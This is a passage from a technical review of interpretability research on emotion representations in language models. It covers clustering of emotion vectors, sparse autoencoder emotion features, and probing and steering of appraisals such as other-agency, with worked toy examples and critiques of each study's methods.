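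(3 − 0.71) / (4.5 − 0.71) = 0.60

where 4.5 is the average of 4 and 5. Moving one emotion out of eight is enough to lower the index to 0.60, but moving one out of 171 would hardly change it.

### Ten families in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues clustered Claude's 171 emotion vectors using several values of k and published the result for k = 10. Claude named the clusters.

| Cluster | Emotions | Examples |
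|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, excited, optimistic |
| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, content, safe |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, grateful, hopeful |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, triumphant, spiteful |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | amused, playful |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, depressed |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | furious, contemptuous, stubborn |
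| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | afraid, disgusted, surprised |
| Despair and Shame | 32 | sad, guilty, infatuated |

Most of these groups make intuitive sense, but they do not match Ekman's families. Ten clusters are enough for each of his six basic emotions to have its own, yet fear, disgust and surprise share one, while pleasant emotions are spread over at least four. The Hostile Anger cluster comes closest to one of his families. Valence does not fully explain the clusters either, since "proud" is grouped with "vengeful".

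These details depend partly on the choice of k. A larger k might separate surprise from fear, and a smaller one would merge some of the pleasant clusters. Sofroniew and colleagues use the clusters to check that the vectors contain meaningful emotional structure, and do not argue that there are exactly ten families.

### How stable the families are

Hollowell repeated the clustering on Gemma 2 27B with 50 random seeds. The average agreement between two runs was 0.686 on the adjusted Rand index, and the lowest was 0.467. In Hollowell's later study of six Gemma 2 models, the models' averages ranged from 0.656 to 0.717. Agreement between groupings from different models ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so changing the model made about as much difference as changing the seed.

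Gemma's groupings matched Claude's published clusters at 0.660 on average, almost as well as they matched one another. Joy, anger and fear were the most consistent families, while "infatuated", "paranoid", "embarrassed" and "bored" were among the emotions that moved most between runs. Gemma's published grouping put astonishment in its own cluster, separate from fear, but Claude's did not.

Hollowell also measured cohesion, the share of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its own family. Average cohesion was between 0.71 and 0.76 in the six models. In the 27B base model, randomly chosen neighbours would give about 0.12.

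However, families can have high cohesion even without gaps between them. If 171 emotions were evenly spaced along a line and k-means cut the line into ten equal stretches, the average emotion would have more than eight of its ten nearest neighbours in its own stretch. In a space with more dimensions, more points lie near a border, so the score would be lower. A fair test would therefore compare the emotion vectors with a cloud of points that has a similar shape but no gaps.

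Cohesion also depends on family size. Gemma's fatigue family had the lowest score of the ten, 0.28, but it has only four members. Each member can have at most three relatives among its ten neighbours, so the family's score is close to the maximum possible, 0.30.

### Reddit comments instead of averages

An emotion vector averages over many texts, which hides how much the texts differ. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, instead clustered the activations for individual Reddit comments. They used 36,308 comments from GoEmotions, each with exactly one of its 28 labels (27 emotions and neutral). They asked seven instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters each, to identify the emotion in each comment, and recorded the activation at the end of the prompt.

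They then ran k-means with every k from 2 to 35, using the layer of each model where 28 clusters had best matched the labels. The silhouette score was highest at k = 2 in all seven models. The two clusters largely separated positive comments from negative ones, with a balanced accuracy of 0.783 to 0.837, where chance is 0.5. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not divide neatly between them.

The clusters also partly reflected finer emotion categories. With 28 clusters, two comments with the same label landed in the same cluster 14% to 18% of the time. The rate was 5% to 6% for comments with different labels from the same broad family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3% for comments from different families. Fear and nervousness were one of the three pairs most often clustered together in every model. Anger and disgust, which Ekman treats as separate basic emotions, were also clustered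 together more often than most pairs from different families.

To estimate the number of dimensions, Iyer and colleagues averaged the activations for each label and calculated the effective rank of the 28 averages:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. If ten directions shared the variance equally, the effective rank would be 10. The models' effective ranks were roughly 8 to 12, so the averages varied along many more directions than the two-cluster result might suggest. Some of this variation may be noise, because the averages for grief and pride come from only 39 and 51 comments.

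Linear probes recovered many of the fine labels. Iyer and colleagues scored them with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every label equal weight. On held-out comments, the probes scored 0.360 to 0.404 for the 28 labels, 0.514 to 0.556 for seven broad families and 0.623 to 0.654 for four kinds of sentiment. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would score about 0.02 on the 28 labels. The six larger models scored only 0.208 to 0.289 when asked to choose a label from the list. The probes had an advantage because they could learn from thousands of examples how the GoEmotions annotators used each label.

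Broad distinctions organise the activations more strongly than the fine labels do, a pattern Iyer and colleagues call "overcompression". The strength of the pattern depends on the method. In the smallest Llama model, removing the request to identify an emotion lowered agreement between clusters and labels from 0.171 to 0.106, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Related emotions also merged less consistently under a different clustering method. More than a third of the comments were neutral, which could have influenced where k-means placed its centres.

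### Why clusters and probes can disagree

K-means groups activations by the distance between whole activations, so whatever varies most has the greatest influence on the groups. A probe instead learns which differences predict a label and can give the rest little or no weight.

In a toy example, each comment's activation consists of two numbers. The first ranges from −10 to 10 depending on the comment's topic, and the second is 1 for fear and −1 for anger. Two comments expressing fear can be 20 units apart if their topics differ, while a comment expressing fear and one expressing anger on the same topic are only 2 units apart. K-means with two clusters would therefore group the comments by topic. A probe with weights (0, 1) would ignore topic and separate fear from anger perfectly.

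The finding that activations cluster by valence is therefore compatible with probes recovering 28 labels. But the probe results do not establish that activations preserve every distinction between similar emotions, because Iyer and colleagues trained each probe on all the labels together and did not test whether one could separate fear from nervousness when those were the only two options.

The same disagreement appears in human data. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* includes brain scans of 16 people who listened to scenarios meant to evoke happiness, sadness or fear. A classifier trained on those labels identified the intended emotion 46% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but clustering without labels gave results that disagreed with the classifier's. Similar disagreements appeared in physiological measurements and in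 people's reports about Cowen and Keltner's film clips.

### A tree built from a model's answers

Some psychologists organise emotions as a hierarchy, with broad emotions such as joy at the top and more specific ones such as optimism below. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for such a hierarchy in the probabilities that models assign to possible next words. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences expressing varied emotions and added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each. For GPT-2 and three Llama 3.1 models, they then recorded the next-word probability of each of 135 emotion words from Phillip Shaver and colleagues' sorting study.

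For each pair of words a and b, the researchers multiplied the two probabilities in every sentence and added up the results:

C(a, b) = Σₙ Y(n, a) × Y(n, b)

Here Y(n, a) is the probability of word a after sentence n, and T(a) is the sum of C(a, i) over all emotion words i, including a itself. Word a becomes a child of word b if C(a, b)/T(a) exceeds both a chosen threshold and C(a, b)/T(b).

For example, suppose that there are only two sentences and three emotion words:

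| Sentence | Joy | Optimism | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects good news tomorrow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| She is dancing at her wedding | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

For optimism and joy, C is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.20. T is 0.40 for optimism and 1.40 for joy, so C/T is 0.50 for optimism and 0.14 for joy. With a threshold of 0.3, optimism becomes a child of joy.

Under this rule, the parent is the word to which the model gives more total probability, and that word need not be the more general concept. Both ratios have the same numerator, so the second condition only requires T(b) to be larger than T(a). Because the probabilities of the emotion words add up to 1 here, T is a word's total probability over all the sentences. "Joy" might sit above "optimism" because optimism is a kind of joy, or just because "joy" is a more common answer.

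GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree, while the Llama trees became larger and deeper as the models grew. Okawa and colleagues compared the trees with Shaver's emotion wheel, which arranges specific emotions within broad groups, by correlating distances in each tree with distances on the wheel. Counting the steps between emotions in the tree gave correlations of 0.55 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.60 for the 70-billion model and 0.55 for the 405-billion model. A second measure, based on whether two emotions fell in the same cluster, gave 0.38, 0.64 and 0.51. The trees thus share much of the wheel's grouping, and the 70-billion model matched it most closely on both measures.

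Okawa and colleagues found similar groups with GoEmotions comments and with a different prompt. They also applied the method to 126 words for wine aromas and got a tree that resembled a standard wheel used by wine tasters, which they present as evidence that the method generalises. The wine result also limits what the emotion tree can show about human emotion, because it suggests that a model can reproduce the way people classify many kinds of things. A match with Shaver's wheel is good evidence that the model has learned how people group emotion words, whether or not emotions themselves form a hierarchy.

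The match with the emotion wheel also depended on using the models' outputs. When the researchers clustered the models' internal representations of the same 135 emotions, the groups differed from those in psychology. They conclude that their tree is a better way to evaluate what models understand about emotion. But if they prefer the tree because it agrees with the wheel, that agreement is not independent evidence that models organise emotions as people do.

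### Dimensions and categories in the same data

The eight emotions on the line vary along one dimension and also form two groups and four pairs. Likewise, a set of emotion vectors can have a strong valence axis, several weaker dimensions and recognisable families, so finding one of these structures does not rule out the others.

The number of groups also depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Beyond Sentiment* (2012) suggests dividing 32 emotions into two clusters for analysing product reviews, but uses 15 clusters of the same emotions for a visual map. Choosing the number by silhouette score is less arbitrary, but the score is highest for the grouping with the clearest overall separation and can miss finer groups within it.

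Human labels show the same mixture of broad and fine structure. In *GoEmotions: A Dataset of Fine-Grained Emotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) reported that people's judgments reliably distinguished all 27 emotions and that the broadest clusters in those judgments corresponded to sentiment. In *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis To Explore the Structure of Emotions* (2018), a model's predictions for people's posts similarly clustered first into positive and negative emotions, then by arousal. A model that learned perfectly how people label emotions would therefore probably show strong valence clusters too. Iyer and colleagues accept this and say that their results establish a mismatch with the GoEmotions labels, not with human psychology.

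Ekman thinks basic emotions have clear boundaries, so the soft borders between families fit his theory poorly if one extends it to emotion concepts. The soft borders are consistent with both of the main alternatives, since neither Russell nor Cowen and Keltner expect sharp boundaries.

A more direct way to compare these alternatives would be to train one probe on valence and arousal alone and another on the full activations. If the second probe distinguished specific emotions much better, the two dimensions would be leaving out information about categories. Iyer and colleagues used only full activations, so their results do not show how well a probe could do with valence and arousal alone.

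Researchers could also test for gaps by writing stories that change in small steps from clear fear to clear surprise. A sudden jump in the activations would suggest a boundary between the two concepts, while a steady change would suggest a gradient. Existing clusters can't distinguish between these possibilities because k-means divides the data into clusters either way.

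## Emotion features found with sparse autoencoders

Researchers need a list of emotions to build emotion vectors or train probes, but not to train a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder learns to represent a model's activations on ordinary text using a large dictionary of directions, and researchers look for emotions in the dictionary afterwards. If fear and disgust appeared as separate entries without being specified in advance, this might be good evidence that the model represents them separately. In the studies so far, however, researchers have used lists of emotions to choose which entries to examine.

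### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training makes the following loss as small as possible over many activations:

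loss = |h − ĥ|² + β × (sum of the values in z)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, that pushes most features to zero. Some versions instead keep only the k largest values, or set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

In a toy model, the activation for a sentence about a lost dog is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains three directions: (1, 0) for animals, (0, 1) for loss and (0.6, 0.8) for lost pets. The decoder can rebuild the activation exactly with values of 3 for animals and 4 for loss, or with a value of 5 for lost pets alone. The penalty is lower with the lost-pets feature because the values add up to 5 instead of 7. A combination that recurs often in the training text therefore tends to get its own feature. Real dictionaries have room for many such combinations. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584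 numbers, and the public dictionaries for that model have 16,384 or 131,072 features.

Sparse autoencoder features start out unlabelled. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to label them. A language model is given some texts on which a feature is highly active and others on which it is not, and proposes a concept that only the active texts share. To check the label, researchers have a language model judge whether further texts contain the concept, then measure how well its judgements match the feature's activity on those texts. A label can still be too narrow or too broad. For example, "fear" would be too broad for a feature that responds to horror fiction but not to descriptions of a worried parent.

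Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without emotion labels, which the researcher uses only afterward to pick out features. With tens of thousands of features available, this selection can create a match with the labels almost as easily as training a probe can. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, and less useful for detecting or steering known ones, where simpler methods have often done better. Searching for 26 or 27 emotions from a psychologist's list means looking for known concepts.

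### An emotion space in English and Chinese

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used public sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They studied 26 of Cowen and Keltner's 27 emotion categories, leaving out sexual desire. In their list, "entrancement" seems to have become "entrapment", which is paired with the Chinese word for a trap.

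To find the features for each emotion, they used Small World of Words, a database in which people give three associations for each cue word. For joy, they collected every word people gave in response to "joy" and every cue that people answered with "joy". This produced about 290 English words and 241 Chinese words per emotion. They kept up to ten words whose features were most similar to those of the emotion word. Each emotion's set contained every feature that was active on any of these words, and they call the 26 sets together a computational emotion space.

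Under this rule, the English emotion space contains 8,249 of the 16,384 features (50%) in the dictionary used for the main Gemma analysis, and the Chinese space contains 7,947. Each of the 26 English emotions has 1,277 features on average, so the average feature in the space belongs to about four emotions (26 × 1,277 / 8,249 = 4.0). A feature that responds to abstract nouns, or to any word standing alone, would qualify. The English share is smaller in later layers, at 28% in layer 20 and 15% in layer 31. But without a comparison, such as applying the same steps to 26 kinds of tool, it's hard to know how much of the space concerns emotion.

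Wu and colleagues conclude that valence and arousal underlie this feature space. They trained a second network, CEBRA-Behaviour, to compress the features of 9,215 English words and 6,780 Chinese words into three numbers per word. The training data included each word's emotion category, and the network learned to place words from the same category close together. All three resulting dimensions correlated with human ratings of both valence and arousal.

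The category labels make this result easy to get. People associate "joy" mostly with pleasant words and "fear" mostly with unpleasant ones, so an arrangement that separates the categories also partly sorts words by valence. If the network had scattered the 26 categories at random along a dimension, the correlation between their positions and their average valence would still typically be about 1/√25, or 0.2, whether positive or negative. Even if variation within categories halved this to 0.1, it would be well above the roughly 0.05 that is highly significant with 7,178 rated words. The maps do show smooth gradients of valence, which a random arrangement would not produce. Compressing the features without the labels would have been a fairer test of whether those gradients come from the model.

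In a separate experiment that did not use the labelled map, Wu and colleagues trained regression models to predict human ratings of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words from sparse autoencoder features, then tested the predictions on held-out words. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, as it was for emotion vectors. A regression trained in one language also predicted ratings in the other, though less accurately. Wu and colleagues show the correlations between predicted and human ratings only in a bar chart. The correlation needed to beat chance was at most 0.01, so even poor predictions could be statistically significant.

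Features in both the English and the Chinese space predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, and better than features in neither space. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the shared features capture emotional meaning across languages. The excluded features, those in neither space, may instead be poor at representing single words of any kind. They were inactive on all of the roughly 520 words used to build the two spaces, so they might also predict a word's length or concreteness badly. In the main Gemma dictionary, the shared features are also nearly as numerous as the excluded ones (5,662 and 5,850). Wu and colleagues found the same advantage across dictionaries, and it is more impressive at layer 31, where only 754 features are shared and 13,449 are excluded.

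To steer the models, Wu and colleagues narrowed each emotion's set of features, for example from 986 to 45 for fear in Gemma, and added the directions of the remaining features to the activations. The models then wrote a sentence around each of 400 neutral words. For all six emotions tested, stronger steering made a separate classifier more confident that the sentences expressed the target emotion. For the wider list of emotions, the paper gives examples of answers to questions. Steered towards anger, Gemma described a moving painting as an insult. Steered towards confusion, it described a scientist who felt overwhelming loneliness on receiving a Nobel Prize, so the mood changed but not in the intended way. These experiments show that the directions influence emotional tone, which is compatible with every theory of emotion.

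### Concentrated fear and distributed disgust

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, chose features by their effect on a model's answers. They used seven Gemma and Llama models and 9,870 short texts whose writers had named their own emotion. Each model read a text and had to complete the phrase "the emotion implied is" with one of Ekman's six basic emotions. The researchers selected features for each emotion in four steps:

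1. They kept features that were active in at least 1% of the texts and among the top 10% in average activity for that emotion.
2. They set each of these features to zero and recorded how much the model's score for each emotion word changed. This score, called a logit, determines the word's probability. A rise of 1 multiplies the odds of that word against any other by about 2.7.
3. They calculated how evenly the feature's effects were spread over the six emotions, and kept features with uneven effects.
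4. They ranked the remaining features by effect, removed the top ones together, and kept the smallest group at which the combined effect levelled off.

The third step uses entropy. If w is the feature's effect on one emotion's score, that emotion's share is p = |w| / (sum of |w| over all six), and

normalised entropy = −Σ p ln p / ln 6

The result is 0 if the feature affects only one emotion and 1 if it affects all six equally. Here are three made-up features:

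| Feature | Anger | Disgust | Fear | Joy | Sadness | Surprise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fear | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Anger and disgust | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Unpleasantness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

For the fear feature, the effects add up to 1, so the shares equal the effects. Fear contributes −0.80 × ln 0.80 = 0.18, and the other five emotions contribute 5 × (−0.04 × ln 0.04) = 0.64. Dividing the total, 0.82, by 1.79 gives 0.46.

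A statistical model then divided the real features into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, and Shu and colleagues kept the low-entropy group. As the table shows, a feature that affects anger and disgust equally can count as more selective than one that mostly affects fear. A feature for general unpleasantness has the highest possible entropy, so this selection discards it. Since that is the kind of feature we would expect from Russell's valence axis, the surviving features' apparent specificity to particular emotions is not evidence against his theory.

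About 251 features per model survived. The averages below cover 11 combinations of model and dictionary:

| Emotion | Selected features | Average effect per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.040 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.098 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.563 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.507 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.378 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.277 |

Fear depends on a few strong features, while disgust is spread over about twice as many weak ones. Removing the selected features at a single layer changed correct "fear" answers most easily and correct "disgust" answers least easily. When the researchers copied the values of disgust features from disgust texts into the model's processing of other texts, the answer often changed to "anger" instead of "disgust".

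The contrast between fear and disgust depends partly on the dictionary. Shu and colleagues compared two dictionaries with different levels of sparsity for the tuned version of Gemma 3 12B. In the first, fear was concentrated in 20 features with an average effect of 2.07, while disgust had 34 features averaging 0.66. In the second, fear was no longer concentrated. It had 103 features averaging 0.20, and disgust had 112 averaging 0.29.

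Concentration alone also doesn't explain which emotions the models recognise well. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.42 for disgust and only 0.32 for surprise, even though surprise was as concentrated as fear. Shu and colleagues point out that surprise features tend to activate alongside joy features, which may cause models to confuse the two.

Anger and disgust shared more features than any other pair of emotions. Their average overlap was 0.12, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets. With 40 anger features and 72 disgust features, this would mean 12 in common. Even this pair therefore had mostly separate features, although the entropy step favours separation. The two sets also tended to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.48.

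Shu and colleagues clustered the activity of disgust features and read the texts that activated each cluster most. In some models, but not all, they found two clusters, which they describe as bodily and social disgust. In Gemma 2 2B, the texts for bodily disgust described eating a spoiled pistachio and watching someone eat live worms, among other things. Those for social disgust included a soldier's cruelty and a man who avoided responsibility for his family's suffering. The boundary is loose, since the social cluster also included people spitting on the street.

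These patterns might reflect emotion itself, since cruelty may well make people feel both disgust and anger. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that a text labelled "disgust" can contain anger too. The patterns might also reflect how people use words, because someone who calls a politician disgusting may just be angry. Earlier work with human annotators also found that the two labels often occur together. A model that learned English usage well would have overlapping features for disgust and anger under either explanation.

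The scores also depend partly on the dataset. Shu and colleagues learned a multiplier for each selected feature from 400 labelled texts per emotion, which raised the average disgust score from 0.42 to 0.68. So much of the information needed to match the writers' labels was already in the models, but it had too little weight. Across all six emotions, the average score rose by 0.10 on texts from the same collections but only about 0.05 on two other datasets, so part of the gain must have come from learning how particular collections use the labels.

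None of these explanations fully accounts for why the models consistently favored "anger" over "disgust" when the writer had chosen "disgust". Shu and colleagues suspect a bias in the models but say that their experiments cannot distinguish it from the effect of ambiguous labels. To find out, researchers could ask writers to rate all six emotions for each event. If anger features were still active on texts that writers rated high on disgust and zero on anger, ambiguous labels would be a less likely explanation for the overlap.

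### The search for 27 emotions

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) looked for a feature for each of 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Presa and de Oliveira attribute their list to Cowen and Keltner, though it includes envy and embarrassment where Wu and colleagues' list has relief and awkwardness. For most emotions, they first found features whose directions made related words more likely, such as "boring" and "bored" for boredom. A language model rated how well those words fitted the emotion. The researchers then steered with the best candidates and had five language models, including the one that rated the words, judge the emotion in the resulting scenes.

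In Llama, single features passed for 24 of the 27 emotions. Disgust passed only partially, and joy and adoration had no single feature that worked. For each of these last two, Presa and de Oliveira tried five combinations:

- For joy, the winner added a feature for excitement to one for a reverent, grateful narrator. All 15 judgments (five judges on three scenes) were "joy".
- For adoration, it added a feature for romance to the same narrator and to a feature for showing emotion through physical detail. Twelve of the 15 judgments were "adoration", with 11 needed to pass.

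Presa and de Oliveira argue that the results cannot be due to chance. If judges chose at random among 15 emotions, a majority would pick the right one for only about 0.3% of scenes. But judges who read the same scene do not choose at random, and if the scene happens to be cheerful, all five may say "joy". Suppose that a pleasant but otherwise irrelevant combination gives a joyful scene 40% of the time. Three scenes out of three would be joyful with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and the chance that at least one of five such combinations succeeds is

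1 − (1 − 0.064)⁵ = 0.28

The joy result is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the combination kept its perfect score at two higher strengths. The adoration result is much weaker, because it barely passed and only one of three scenes counted as adoration when judges had to choose from 15 emotions. Presa and de Oliveira describe both combinations as post hoc. To confirm the results, they would need to fix each combination and test it on new scenes against many random combinations of equal strength.

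They also made several attempts with single features. The features for craving and envy failed at a steering strength of 12 but passed at 16. In Gemma, the researchers at first confirmed features for only 3 of the 15 emotions they had added to an initial 12. After they tried more strengths and more kinds of feature, and changed the question they asked the judges, that number rose to 11, for a total of 23 out of 27. Llama's total rose to 27, partly because steering with a feature tied to phrases like "As a language model" produced scenes that judges labelled "disgust", though it would be odd to call that feature the model's representation of disgust.

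The judges also chose "confusion" too readily. One of only two random features used as controls produced incoherent text, which the judges labelled as confusion in six of seven cases. Strong steering can make any text incoherent. At a strength of 14, the Llama feature for aesthetic appreciation produced text labelled "confusion" in all three scenes, the same score as the feature chosen for confusion. The confusion feature promotes words such as "misconception", so it may really represent confusion, but the steering test cannot establish this. No people checked the judges' decisions.

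Joy had a single feature in Gemma, so the need to combine features also seems to depend on the model or its dictionary, and doesn't show that joy is made of excitement and gratitude. The catalogue is also weak evidence about Cowen and Keltner's theory, because a dictionary of 131,072 features could probably supply one for each of 27 categories in other domains too, such as kinds of weather. Cowen and Keltner claim that gradients connect the emotion categories and that general scales such as valence cannot replace them, but searching for one feature at a time tests neither claim.

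### Why a dictionary can break up a circle

Russell's circumplex is continuous, with intermediate emotions at every angle. Sparse autoencoders represent activations with separate features, and their training can split a continuous circle into several features.

Suppose a model represents emotions on a circle of radius 1, with valence as the horizontal axis and arousal as the vertical one. Feature values cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs four features to cover both axes: pleasant, unpleasant, activated and calm. Excitement lies at 45 degrees, at (0.71, 0.71). Reconstructing it from these features takes a value of 0.71 for "pleasant" and 0.71 for "activated", a total of 1.41. With a dedicated feature at 45 degrees, the total is only 1. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours adding a feature for excitement.

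The same applies to distress at 135 degrees, depression at 225 and relaxation at 315. With eight features, one at each of Russell's main positions, the total never exceeds 1.08. Extra features between those positions would lower this maximum further. An analyst inspecting this dictionary would find separate features for excitement, distress, depression and relaxation, even though the circle is continuous.

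Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, using continuous concepts such as colour, temperature and years. They distinguish two extremes. At one, a small group of features captures the shape and is active together everywhere on it, as the valence and arousal axes would be for a circle. (If feature values cannot be negative, even this takes some switching between opposite features.) At the other, the features tile the shape, each responding to only one stretch of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a mixture that they call dilution, in which many overlapping features cover the same shape. With the concept of years, some features responded to a decade, while others responded to the final digit and so became active once every ten years.

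The results of Bhalla and colleagues make it risky to use individual features as evidence about the circumplex, although they did not test emotions and nobody has shown that emotion features tile a circle. Separate features for fear and anger would be expected whether these emotions were distinct categories or neighbouring parts of a circle. A model could also have a valence axis without having a single valence feature. Counting features cannot reveal the number of emotions either, because the count depends on the size and sparsity of the dictionary, as it did for fear in Gemma 3 12B.

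Researchers testing for a ring would have to examine groups of features together. The directions of neighbouring features are a poor guide to which ones belong in a group. Bhalla and colleagues got better groups by looking at which features tend to be active together or to exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each is active. They then projected the original activations onto the space spanned by a group's directions, which recovered the continuous shapes of colours and weekdays better than the feature values did. The same method could show whether the projected activations for emotions form a ring in Russell's order, and whether stories that fall between two emotions fill the gaps. Researchers could also run the test on the original activations without a sparse autoencoder. If the two tests agreed, the result would be less likely to be an artefact of the autoencoder.

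## Probing and changing appraisals inside a model

Russell's ring and Cowen and Keltner's gradients are claims about how emotions are arranged, whereas appraisal theory is the claim that a person's judgments about a situation determine which emotion follows. A woman whose dog escaped during a storm is likely to be sad, but if she remembers that she left the gate open, her sadness should turn into guilt. If a language model works out emotions in a similar way, strengthening its representation of "I caused this" should change its answer about what she feels from "sadness" to "guilt", even though the text stays the same.

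Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) carried out the main experiment of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They looked for the layers where ten models infer an emotion, trained probes for appraisals, and used the probes' directions to steer one of the models.

### The episodes

The texts came from crowd-enVENT, a collection by Enrica Troiano and colleagues. Each contributor described an event that had made them feel a particular emotion and rated their own appraisals of it from 1 to 5. For example, someone who was proud of baking a strawberry cobbler gave it 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the extent to which another person caused the event. Tak and colleagues report that the collection has 6,800 episodes with 13 labels (12 emotions and neutral) and 23 appraisal ratings, though their appendix lists only 21.

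The researchers tested ten models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model two worked examples, then an episode, and prompted it to name the emotion. They compared only the probabilities of the 13 labels. Every model matched the writer's label about 40% of the time or more, compared with about 7% for chance and about 50% for human readers.

For the rest of the study, Tak and colleagues kept only the episodes that a model had labelled correctly. They did the appraisal work on their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which lost more than half of its episodes this way:

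| Writer's emotion | Episodes | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 550 | 459 |
| Fear | 550 | 406 |
| Pride | 550 | 306 |
| Joy | 550 | 188 |
| Sadness | 550 | 162 |
| Guilt | 275 | 140 |
| Trust | 550 | 23 |
| Shame | 275 | 6 |
| All 13 labels | 6,600 | 2,740 |

The model labelled more of the sad episodes "anger" (188) than "sadness".

### Where the model settles on an emotion

Each layer of these models has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes it there. The layer adds both outputs to the activation from the layer below:

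h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the attention output of layer l and m(l) the feed-forward output. Tak and colleagues trained linear emotion probes on h(l), a(l) and m(l) at the last token, just before the model answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes on h(l) improved up to layer 10 of 16 and then hardly changed. Probes on the other models also levelled off around the middle layers.

To find out which parts the model uses, the researchers turned to activation patching. They ran the model on one episode, such as an angry one, and saved an activation x. They then ran it on an episode with a different emotion, such as a sad one, and put the saved activation in the same place:

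x(sad episode) ← x(angry episode)

If the answer changes to "anger", the transplanted activation carries information that determines the answer. Unlike a steering direction, the activation is one the model computed from ordinary text.

Transplanting attention outputs changed the emotion only in a few middle layers (9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B). Transplanting feed-forward outputs worked in slightly later layers. Transplanting the whole activation h worked from about layer 10 to the end, as expected, because by then h contains nearly everything the model needs for its answer. Ablating the attention output at layer 10, by setting it to zero, sharply reduced accuracy, while doing so in later layers had little effect. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention in the middle layers collects emotional information from the episode and brings it to the last token.

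The middle layers might be where a model prepares any one-word answer. To check, the researchers asked for the first word of each episode instead of the emotion, and patching then worked best in the final layers. However, copying a word doesn't require interpreting the text. Asking the model where each episode took place would be a better control, because it would show whether the middle layers are specific to emotion or classify texts in general.

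### Reading appraisals from activations

For each appraisal, Tak and colleagues trained a regression probe to predict the writer's rating. The probe's weights form the appraisal's vector, v. They report results for pleasantness, unpleasantness, self-agency, other-agency, predictability and suddenness. On held-out episodes, the probes did poorly in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and improved until about layer 10, much as the emotion probes had.

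A probe could pass this test even if the model did not represent appraisals. Angry writers tend to rate other-agency high and guilty writers tend to rate it low, so the probe could detect the emotion and predict that emotion's average rating. Suppose half of the episodes are angry and half are guilty, with average other-agency ratings of 4.5 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A probe that detects only the emotion would then explain 1.5² = 2.25 of the total variance of 1.5² + 1² = 3.25, or 69%. Keeping only correctly labelled episodes may make the problem worse, since these are probably typical of their emotion. A stricter test would check whether the probe can predict differences within one emotion, for example between a guilty driver who caused a crash and a guilty passenger who did not.

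Tak and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the emotion probes' weights and the appraisal vectors for pleasantness and other-agency. The pairings made psychological sense in every layer, but the similarity was strongest in the early layers and fell almost to zero by the last. The researchers conclude that the model's emotion representations build on appraisals, and that the two diverge in later layers.

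Both parts of this conclusion are doubtful. The similarity is strongest where the linear probes are least accurate. An early probe may rely on crude cues such as unpleasant words, which would help to predict both anger and low pleasantness and would make the two vectors alike. (A small neural network recovered emotions from the early layers much better than a linear probe did, so the information is there, but these vectors capture little of it.)

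The decline in similarity between the emotion and appraisal probes also does not establish that the model represents emotions and appraisals separately. Suppose a toy model's activations consist of two numbers that are always equal. An emotion probe with weights (1, 0) and an appraisal probe with weights (0, 1) would have a cosine similarity of 0 but give identical readings for every text.

### Steering one appraisal at a time

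Appraisals overlap. Events caused by other people are often unpleasant in this kind of data, so adding the vector for other-agency might also make the model treat an episode as more unpleasant. To prevent this, Tak and colleagues removed the part of each appraisal vector that the other appraisal vectors could account for:

z = (I − P) v, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

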